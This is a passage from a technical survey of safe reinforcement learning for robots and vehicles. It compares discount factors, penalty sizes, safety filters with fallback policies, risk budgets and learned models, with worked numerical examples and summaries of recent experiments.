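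The table gives their settings and the implications for an exact estimate of discounted risk. The fourth column shows the earliest point at which a failure that is certain to happen exceeds the threshold. The last column shows the largest constant risk that stays within the threshold.

| Robot | γ for safety | Risk threshold | Warning before a certain failure | Constant risk allowed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
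| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps | 29% |
| Cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps | 25% |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps | 17% |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step | 44% |

These estimates can signal an imminent fall but provide almost no information about long-run safety. The humanoid could have a 44% chance of falling at every step and still stay within its threshold. Thomas and colleagues' own algorithm looked ten steps ahead, and this longer lookahead may explain part of its advantage in the comparison.

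Such low values of γ may have worked best for the other methods because a high γ can mark every state as dangerous early in training, when a robot falls often. If it falls about once every 100 steps whatever state it is in, its discounted risk at γ = 0.99 is 0.50 everywhere, which is above all four thresholds. At γ = 0.6 the risk is 0.015, and only states just before a fall stand out. A higher γ becomes usable as the robot improves. At one fall in 10,000 steps, the discounted risk at γ = 0.99 is only 0.01, and the estimate can then pick out a certain fall more than 90 steps away, even at the humanoid's threshold of 0.4.

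## Using a fallback policy while the agent acts

Penalties and cost limits change which policy is optimal, so they protect the machine only if training succeeds. A designer can instead let the agent propose any action and replace unsafe ones before they take effect. This requires a fallback policy and a model that predicts the next state. Earlier, the fallback policy only supplied a safe floor, but here it has to take control of the machine.

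### The check and its proof

Call a state covered if the fallback, starting there, never commits a violation. At every step, the safety filter works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. It simulates the fallback from that state to check whether the state is covered.
3. If the state is covered, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the fallback chooses the action for this step.

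Suppose that outcomes are deterministic, the model is exact and the current state is covered. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is covered, because that is what the check tests. If the action fails, the fallback acts instead, and the next state is on the fallback's path from the current state. That path is safe forever, so the next state is also covered. By induction, if the first state is covered, every later state is too, and no covered state is a violation.

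The proof doesn't use rewards, γ or the failure horizon H. It holds even for an untrained agent that proposes actions at random, so the filter can protect a machine starting at the first step of training.

The induction fails if the filter simulates the fallback for only N steps. In the braking example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 68 metres from the pedestrian, and the filter simulates three seconds of full braking. The agent proposes to keep its speed, which would bring the car within 48 metres of the pedestrian. As shown earlier, that position passes a three-second test, so the filter approves the action. The fallback takes over at the next step, but the car can no longer stop before reaching the pedestrian.

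The flaw arises when the fallback takes over. The last check showed only that the fallback was safe for N steps, so after it has taken N steps in a row, nothing is known about whether the next one is safe.

The two-part proof described earlier fixes this by requiring the simulated path to end, within N steps, in a set where the fallback stays safe forever. When the fallback takes a step, the rest of its path still ends in that set, so the induction holds. A four-second check of this kind would have rejected the action at 68 metres, when braking immediately would still have stopped the car. With this requirement, a short simulation can only make the filter too cautious, because the filter rejects states from which the fallback needs more than N steps to reach the set.

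### Ending the agent's episode at an override

If outcomes are random, even the fallback may carry some risk. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, therefore compare the proposed action with the fallback. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated discounted risk of taking action a in state s and following the fallback from then on. The filter overrides the action if

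Q(s, a) − Q(s, fallback) > η

where η is a small threshold. The left-hand side is called an advantage, although here a positive value means extra risk.

*Recovery RL* instead compares the risk itself with a threshold. Suppose the agent is in a bad position where the fallback has a risk of 0.9 and the proposed action has a risk of 0.7. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 on total risk would reject the action and switch to the fallback, even though the fallback is more dangerous. The advantage rule lets the agent act, so the fallback has to be reasonably safe only from the starting states, not from every state.

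Wagener and colleagues also want the agent to be safe after training, when the filter is gone. They train it on a substitute problem in which an override ends the episode with a reward of −1. In the real task, the fallback then brings the machine to safety, but the agent learns only from what happened up to the override. The substitute problem has no separate cost limit, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it.

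In the substitute problem, any negative reward for an override is enough to make forbidden actions worse than permitted ones, whatever γ is, so a penalty of 1 works even though it is much smaller than those in earlier sections. The task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every state with a forbidden action also has a permitted one, since the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the fallback. Choosing a permitted action each time gives a return of at least 0 from that point on, while an override gives −1. The penalty is also immediate, so the agent can't collect rewards before it and discounting doesn't shrink it.

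If task rewards are negative, the agent may trigger an override to avoid collecting more of them, as the earlier agents did by crashing. The designer should therefore first shift the rewards so that the lowest is 0. If some states have no permitted action, the failure horizon applies again. An agent that earns 1 a step for ten steps and then reaches such a state has a return of about 8.7, even after the penalty, which is more than the return of 5 from a safe path that earns 0.05 a step. The filter would still stop this agent during training, but the agent would have no such safeguard afterwards.

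This probably happened in one of Wagener and colleagues' experiments. A simulated half-cheetah robot earned reward for running forward and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple filter that predicted the height one step ahead allowed no violations in training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. The researchers suspect that some states had no permitted action. Filters that predicted several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the filters.

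Their other robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. The fallback policy was to brake. All versions of the method earned higher returns, were safer after training and had fewer violations during training than the three comparison methods, which used cost limits. On the half-cheetah, the method had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the comparison methods, and it ended up performing about as well as the best-known of them, constrained policy optimization (CPO).

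### How the bounds depend on the discount factor

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained policy running without the filter:

discounted risk ≤ Q₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

lost return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Here Q₀ is the estimated risk of the fallback from the start, σ bounds how much too low the risk estimates can be from one step to the next, and ε is how far the agent's return falls short of the best return in the substitute problem. The lost return is measured against any policy the designer picks for comparison, and P is the discounted probability that this comparison policy would trigger an override.

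The factor 1/(1 − γ) makes the first bound demanding. At γ = 0.99, an η of 0.01 contributes 1, and since discounted risk never exceeds 1, the bound then gives no information. A sharper version appears inside the proof for the filtered agent. If Q₀ is 0 and x = σ + η, its discounted risk is at most

x/(1 − γ + x)

which is 0.5 for the same numbers. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a constant risk at every step, because an agent can use up the allowance at each step. To keep the discounted risk below 0.01, η can be only about 0.0001, even with perfect estimates.

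The term ε is just as important. Returns can reach 100 at γ = 0.99, so an agent within 1% of the maximum may have an ε of 1, which again makes the safety bound vacuous. A larger penalty for overrides reduces this effect. With a penalty of K instead of 1, Wagener and colleagues' more general result replaces ε with ε/K in the safety bound, and the first term of the performance bound becomes (K + 1/(1 − γ))P. If ε is 1, raising K from 1 to 100 cuts the ε term in the safety bound from 1 to 0.01 and only about doubles the first term of the performance bound, from 101P to 200P. This assumes that the agent still gets within 1 of the best return, which may be harder with a larger penalty.

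### A budget for the total risk

A risk threshold on each step lets small risks add up over many steps. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead require the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most p. Their method requires a task with finitely many states and actions, and the designer must know the part of the task's dynamics that affects safety.

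The first step is to compute the lowest achievable risk from every state. The usual method starts with an estimate of zero for the safe states and raises it step by step, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use methods that give a proven upper bound on the risk.

The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at p. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state, subject to two rules. The probability-weighted average of the new budgets cannot exceed the current budget. And no state may receive less than the upper bound on its lowest achievable risk, so an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1. The shield offers only choices that satisfy both rules. Every policy restricted in this way provably keeps the total risk at or below p, during training and afterwards.

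The earlier agent that could earn 1 instead of 0.2 by taking a 0.5% risk shows the difference. Each gamble was acceptable on its own at p = 1%, and the agent repeated it until a violation was likely. With a budget of 1%, the first gamble leaves a surviving agent with 0.5025%, because

0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.005025 = 0.01

After a second gamble, the remaining allowed risk is 0.0025%. That is too little for a third, although the agent could gamble again with a probability of about 0.5%. Its total risk never exceeds 1%, however long it runs.

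When rewards are discounted and risk is not, the best policy may depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, which the budget also lets the agent track. If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy in the shielded task is the best of all policies that respect the limit. If only upper bounds on those risks are known, the return of the best shielded policy approaches that optimum as the bounds tighten, as long as some policy has a total risk strictly below p.

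Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks with limits from 0.1% to 5%, including a version of Pacman with about 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two methods based on cost limits. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unrestricted agent, but it learned much more slowly in a task where the shortest route ran through lava and it had to find a detour.

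### When overrides cost no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not lower the return an agent can eventually reach. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if every possible next state is in the viability kernel.

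The proof relies on the filter always producing a safe action and leaving safe proposals unchanged. In every state, the best result over all proposals therefore equals the best result over all safe actions. The filtered task and the task limited to safe actions thus have the same Bellman equation. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two tasks have the same optimal values. A policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return, as long as it runs through the same filter.

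The optimum doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one, because an optimal agent can propose the best safe action itself. The agent also needs no penalty and no information about the filter.

The comparison is with the best policy that never risks a violation. A policy that accepts a small risk may earn more, but the filter rules it out. The theorem also requires the agent to start inside the kernel. If gusts could, however rarely, push a drone into a wall from any state, the kernel is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The result covers only the return after training has converged, so the filter may still slow learning down or speed it up.

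Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds per method. The first filter used a learned estimate of each state's safety value, trained with the discounted safety Bellman equation. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the unfiltered methods. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car stopped in time. It allowed no violations, as expected from the induction proof for an exact simulator.

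When the car had to reach a goal, both filtered agents matched the final return of an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at a violation. When it had to drive round a circle, the agent with the simulation-based filter got a higher return than the ordinary agent. An optimal unfiltered agent could have copied the safe policy and done at least as well, so the filter must have helped the agent learn. Oh and colleagues suggest that it kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes.

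The simulation-based filter isn't perfect, because it rejects any state from which its fallback fails to stop in time, even if another policy could stay safe. So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't explain the filter's performance.

### The price of a cautious fallback

Suppose a car drives through fog and can always see 75 metres of clear road ahead. Its reward is proportional to its speed, which can be at most 20 metres a second. Before each step, the filter must check that the car can drive for one more second and then stop within the visible distance. At top speed, the car travels 20 metres in that second and another 50 metres under a fallback that slows it by 5 metres a second in each step. The total is 70 metres, so the car may drive at top speed.

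Now suppose the fallback brakes half as hard. From top speed it needs 20 + 90 = 110 metres, and the highest steady speed that passes the check is about 15.9. The agent loses a fifth of its reward, even though the car's brakes are as good as before and it never has to use the fallback. More training won't recover the loss, because the filter rejects every faster policy. The agent loses the same fraction at every γ.

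Wagener and colleagues also prove that, among their filters with η = 0 and the lowest achievable risk from the start, the one that uses the safest policy as the fallback and is built on its exact risk leaves the agent the most room to explore.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve the fallback by learning most of it. They prove safety only for a small set of states around an equilibrium, where a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. Outside this set, a learned policy steers the machine into it. The filter simulates that policy and requires it to reach the set within a fixed time without a violation, so a badly trained policy makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

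They train the fallback policy to maximise a discounted safe-arrival value. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the value is β^N if the policy reaches the set safely in N steps, and 0 if it commits a violation first or never arrives. At β = 0.99, the value is 0.90 for arriving in 10 steps and 0.37 for arriving in 100. Maximising this value selects the fastest safe route, so the policy can reach the set within the time limit from as many states as possible. Without discounting, every safe arrival would have a value of 1, and maximising the value would not favour faster routes.

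This works because their tasks are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the same discount can make a faster, riskier route worth more than a slower, safer one. At β = 0.99, a route that arrives in 5 steps with a 90% chance and otherwise fails is worth 0.86, while one that always arrives in 20 steps is worth 0.82.

The learned fallback outperformed a hand-designed one in both experiments. In the first, a vehicle followed a winding course that went outside its lane. The learned fallback covered 33% of the tested region, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one, and the vehicle's typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. In the second, a quadrotor flew a vertical loop whose top was above a 3-metre ceiling. Near the ceiling, the share of states from which the fallback could recover rose from 35.5% to 69.3%, and the position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. Neither fallback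 allowed a violation in 10,000 test episodes per task.

Yun and colleagues' filter changes the proposed action to the nearest one that keeps the fallback available, rather than switching to the fallback outright. The agent trains with this correction in place. They prove that the best policy trained this way is the best the filter allows, and that it is also the best of all safe policies if the filter allows an optimal safe policy. When they removed the filter from the trained quadrotor, none of the episodes were safe. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. An agent trained with such a filter can come to rely on it completely, so the designer has to deploy the two together.

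### How rare errors add up

The induction needs every check to be right. Suppose a robot makes ten checks a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 a day. Suppose also that each check has the same small, independent chance h of approving an action that leads to a violation. The chance of at least one violation in n checks is

1 − (1 − h)^n

The table compares this with the discounted risk at γ = 0.99, treating each such error as an immediate violation.

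| Chance of a harmful error per check | Violation within a day | Violation within 250 days | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 25% | over 99.99% | 0.0099% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.29% | 51% | 0.000099% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0029% | 0.72% | 0.00000099% |

The discounted risk in the first row looks negligible, but the robot has a one-in-four chance of a violation on its first day. To keep the chance below 1% over 250 days, h can be at most about 1 in 7 billion. Tests alone can hardly establish an h this low, since even 10,000 episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with one failure in about every 3,300 episodes.

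The chance h that a harmful action gets through on a given check is the rate at which the agent proposes unsafe actions multiplied by the rate at which the filter misses them. If each rate is 1 in 1,000, h is 1 in a million. An agent with no penalty for overrides has no reason to propose fewer unsafe actions. If it proposes one every ten steps, the same filter lets through a harmful action about once in 10,000 checks, and the chance of a violation within an hour is 97%. If a penalty for overrides reduces unsafe proposals to 1 in 100,000, the chance of a violation over a whole day is 0.29%.

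## Training with learned models and value estimates

The penalty lemma compares exact values, which an agent can compute only if it knows how the machine responds to every action. In practice, the agent has to learn both the responses and the values from data. Thomas and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee still holds if the agent always assumes the worst outcome possible under its model.

### The pessimistic Bellman operator

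Suppose that for each state s and action a the model gives a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), instead of a single prediction. The model is calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. Thomas and colleagues replace the ordinary Bellman update with a pessimistic one, which they call the Bellmin operator:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ min max Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the states s′ in the model's set, and the maximum is over the agent's next actions a′. A forbidden state still gives −C at every step forever.

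Like the discounted safety equation, this update is a contraction, so it has only one solution. If the model is calibrated, the solution never exceeds the true optimal value, because the minimum is over a set of next states that includes the true one.

The theorem then says that if some action in a state has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. The proof is short. A sufficient penalty keeps the true value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ), and the pessimistic value is no higher. Any action that reaches this threshold must therefore be safe, and the highest-valued action reaches it. (C again needs the extra step in the exponent.)

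The braking car shows why calibration matters. A model trained on dry roads predicts the usual 50-metre stop from 20 metres a second. If the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres a second per step on a wet road, instead of 5, it needs 60 metres. At 55 metres from the pedestrian, the car is in an irrecoverable state, although the model predicts that it can stop in time. A set that includes both braking responses would avoid this mistake.

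But a set can also be too wide. If there are so few data that the model must allow for brakes that slow the car by only 2 metres per second each second, the worst stopping distance is 110 metres. With a large penalty, a car 100 metres away may then have no action that reaches the threshold, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the observed states, but they think the theorem's condition is plausible for states the agent has already visited.

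The theorem also covers only one action at a time, so an action that passes the test can lead to a state where no action passes. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and C = 0.117, so that the threshold is 0. An action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state X in the viability kernel. X has one safe action, which gives no reward. The model's set of possible next states for that action wrongly includes a forbidden state, so its pessimistic value is about −11.6. X also has an unsafe action, which collects 11 rewards of 1 before the violation and is worth −0.009. The first action is then worth about 0.99, so it passes the test, and it is safe. In X, neither action passes, and the agent takes the unsafe one because its value is higher.

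A designer can close this gap with a second pessimistic calculation that sets every task reward to r_min. An action's value then reaches the threshold only if every state in the model's set of possible next states has an action whose value also reaches it. If the model is calibrated, restricting the agent to such actions keeps it safe from step to step.

### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

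Thomas and colleagues' program, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), keeps the penalty but relaxes most of the other conditions:

- The model is a group of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over next states. Their average predictions could serve as the set, but a handful of points will almost never include the exact next state of a robot that moves continuously.
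- The value update averages over the models instead of taking the worst. Thomas and colleagues found that this worked better, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hampered exploration.
- Imagined paths start from observed states and last ten steps. After that, the program relies on its learned value estimate. Longer paths would cover longer failure horizons, but the model's errors build up along them.
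- The program takes the reward bounds from the data, and the agent chooses its actions partly at random.
- The first data come from a random policy, so nothing protects the robot at the start.

Averaging the models' predictions affects the guarantee most. Suppose nine of ten models predict a safe future worth 5 and the tenth predicts an immediate violation worth −11.7. The worst case is −11.7, but the average is 3.33, so the action looks attractive. An agent that uses the average can therefore choose an action that one of its models predicts will cause a violation, if the other predictions are high enough.

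The program trains two copies of the value network and uses the lower of their two estimates. This protects against values that are too high by chance, but not against a hazard that none of the models predicts.

### Results on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. A violation ended the episode. The cheetah committed one if its head touched the ground, and the others if they fell over. All runs used γ = 0.99, with five random seeds per method and a model horizon of ten steps, which worked slightly better than five.

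The experiments compared SMBPO with the same model-based method without the penalty, with a version of that unpenalized method that received a survival bonus, and with four model-free methods. These four were *Recovery RL* and three methods that add a term for estimated risk to the agent's objective, one of which also rejects actions that look too risky. SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the four model-free methods with a fraction of their violations.

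This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because an agent with a model needs fewer real steps to learn and so has fewer chances to fall. The version without a penalty is a better control. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations, so the penalty evidently helped.

In the experiments, a hand-tuned setting also carried over poorly between robots. The tuned value for Lagrangian relaxation, one of the comparison methods, was 1,000 on the hopper and the cheetah but 1 on the ant and the humanoid.

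Larger hand-set values of C led to fewer violations and slower learning. The exact theory predicts neither effect once C is above its threshold, so both must come from the learning process.

### Experiments with the Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their learned penalty, the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates, on the lava grid. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. They averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. When the agent slipped 25% of the time, the learned penalty balanced failure rate and training time well compared with fixed penalties from 0 to 5.

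They then varied the chance of a slip. Without slips, a relatively small learned penalty was enough to keep failures low and returns high. With more slips, the program learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more frequent, because the agent started next to the lava and no penalty could prevent every slip.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten seeds, a standard learning method and two methods with a cost limit of zero earned high returns but collided often. Their short episodes suggest that they took risky routes that earned reward quickly. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns, since the robot was rewarded for moving towards the goal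 and detours earned less. In a simpler task with one large obstacle and five seeds, slips had little effect on failures or returns.

The standard method in the ten-seed comparison kept the penalty of 1. The results therefore show that 1 was too small, but not that a learned penalty is better than a larger fixed one.

The rule for learning the penalty can also raise it without limit when some states are irrecoverable. Suppose the highest value is 1 and the current penalty is 5. A robot one step away from an unavoidable collision is then worth −5, so the difference between the highest and lowest values is 6. The program raises the penalty to 6, which lowers that state's value to −6 and makes the next penalty 7. The penalty levels off only if even the worst state leaves some chance of escape. This may contribute to the behaviour of the trained agents, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe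 as very risk-averse.

### Why large penalties make learning harder

An exact optimiser tolerates any penalty above the threshold, but a learning agent has to estimate the values, and the estimates contain errors.

Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to a fraction f of the penalty K. An unsafe action may then look better than it is by fK, and a safe one worse by the same amount. With rewards from 0 to 1, the safe action is certain to look better only if

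K(γ^(H+1) − 2f) > (1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must exceed 11.7 if f is zero, 13.2 if f is 5% and 21.1 if f is 20%. If f is above about 45%, no penalty is large enough. At γ = 0.6, that limit falls to 0.18%, so a larger penalty is a poor way to compensate for a low discount factor.

If the errors have a fixed size e instead, K must exceed about 11.7 + 2.2e. Setting K moderately above 11.7 then gives useful protection against them, which probably explains why a larger C reduced violations in Thomas and colleagues' experiments.

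Errors in value estimates tend to grow with the penalty. The value drops steeply at the edge of the kernel, and a neural network tends to smooth the drop, which lowers its estimates for nearby safe states. If the penalty K is 1,000, a 1% error is 10 points, while the values of two safe actions may differ by less than 1.

Rare violations can also dominate the training updates. Thomas and colleagues used batches of 256 samples. If one sample is wrong by 1,000 and the other 255 by 0.5 each, the first contributes about 15,700 times as much squared error as the others combined. The network then changes mainly to fit that one sample, and its estimates elsewhere may get worse. *Viability of Future Actions* similarly warns that although the highest possible penalty is best in theory, a very high one may make learned values numerically unstable.

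Exploration also suffers, because a clumsy agent may learn to avoid a task before it can improve, as in the driving example. If the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling into lava at each step along a narrow path, the expected penalty per step is 0.125 at K = 5 and 25 at K = 1,000. A pessimistic model makes this worse because the agent also avoids violations that are possible only in the model.

Massiani and colleagues prove their results for exact values. They do not establish how accurately a neural-network controller must learn those values, or how large a penalty it can handle. The required accuracy can be very high. In their satellite example with a penalty of 136, the gap between the values inside and outside the kernel was about 0.01, so an error of 0.005 on each side could close it.

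### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly support the older findings about small and large penalties, but they also show that a larger penalty does not always make an agent safer.

*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and penalties for breaking rules on the way. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but often broke the rules. With only the penalty, task success fell to zero on every seed, because the agents learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. The most reliable method combined the penalty with credit for following the rules, examples of compliant behaviour and a gradual change in the settings during training.

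Yun and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested penalties of 1 and 1,000 as alternatives to their own method. They started the penalised quadrotor agents from a policy that could already follow the course, to avoid poor early exploration.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trains agents to explore as widely as possible while avoiding holes. When the cost of a hole was lower, the penalty term needed a larger weight to give similar results. This is expected because the agent responds to the product of the cost and the weight.

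*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) provides a clear exception. Its agent can pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 a step. Raising the penalty to 5 did not help when the pillars were larger than in training. At a radius of 5.5 centimetres instead of 3, only 1 of 10 trained agents kept a safe success rate of at least 50%, compared with 1 of 30 at the original penalty. The theory predicts this, because an agent that narrowly misses the pillar receives no penalty, however large the penalty for contact is, and so has no reason to leave a margin. Adding a reward term that depended on the distance to the pillar did produce a margin.

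A margin can also come from randomness during training. In *Viability of Future Actions*, agents had to hold a pendulum at an angle near the failure zone. Those trained with a stronger entropy bonus held it further from that zone.

Hao and colleagues' results on a similar navigation task agree with those of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. Near the end of training, two methods with cost limits still committed violations in 47% and 50% of episodes. A penalty-based method committed violations in 17% of episodes, but its return was 6.8, compared with 19.3 and 22.4 for the other two.

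In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted violations during training on four simulated tasks, with five seeds and γ = 0.99. The table compares an agent with no safety term, one with a penalty based on a measure of stability, and one with a penalty weight that adjusts during training.

| Task | No safety term | Stability penalty | Adjusted weight |
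|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 74 | 19 | 99 |
| Controlling blood glucose | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 2,437 | 8,391 | 262,756 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal | 1,896 | 2,082 | 17,825 |

The stability penalty clearly helped only on the cart. On the quadrotor, its results varied so much between seeds that the standard deviation exceeded the mean. None of the three agents learned to fly to the goal, so the counts there are better evidence of failed learning than of the right penalty size. Cao and colleagues' own method, which blends the agent's action with that of a safe controller, had no violations on any of the four tasks, but it depends on a model good enough to design that controller.

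Recent studies provide less evidence on the discount factor, γ. *Viability of Future Actions* notes that the smallest sufficient penalty depends on γ, and Cao and colleagues kept γ fixed. The claim that a higher γ makes a smaller penalty sufficient therefore still rests mainly on exact calculations.

### Checks for a trained policy

A designer cannot prove that a trained network satisfies the assumptions, but can look for evidence that it does not.

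**Time to failure.** In a simulator, the designer can rewind from each failure to earlier and earlier points and search for a way to avoid it. The observed delay is the number of steps from the first point with no escape to the failure. The longest observed delay is only a lower bound on H, so it is worth training a second agent to postpone failure for as long as possible from those points. If H is 20 instead of 10, the required K at γ = 0.99 rises from 11.7 to 23.5.

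**Reward bounds.** The designer should compare the assumed bounds with the highest and lowest rewards in all runs, including failed ones. If the minimum reward is 0 and the maximum turns out to be 2 instead of the assumed 1, the required penalty doubles. A learned model, such as SMBPO's, may also predict rewards that the real task never gives, so the program should clip the predicted rewards to the bounds.

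A car braking from 20 metres a second is doomed at 48 metres and safe at 60, so its value should be lower at 48. With γ = 0.99, H = 4 and K = 5.15, a doomed state is worth at most −1.0 and a safe one at least 0, so errors of half a point on each side can hide the difference. The designer should compare many such pairs, especially in places the agent rarely visited. Hao and colleagues checked a learned risk estimate this way, using the known stopping distance as a reference. The learned boundary matched the known one over most of the range, but the errors were larger where the agent had explored little.

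In Cao and colleagues' cart task, an episode lasts at most ten seconds (500 steps at 50 steps a second). A policy can pass such a test and still drift towards a failure that takes a minute, so the designer should also test longer runs. A policy can also enter an irrecoverable state just before a run ends, so the designer should let the fallback policy take over at the end of each run and check whether it can keep the machine safe.

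If 300 runs of 1,000 steps pass without a failure, the chance of failure per run is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For runs ten times as long, this upper limit rises to almost 10% if the risk per step is constant, and the tests give no useful limit if the risk rises with time. An eight-hour shift at 50 steps a second has 1.44 million steps. If the designer cannot simulate whole shifts, some tests should start in the conditions of the last hour, with a low battery and hot motors.
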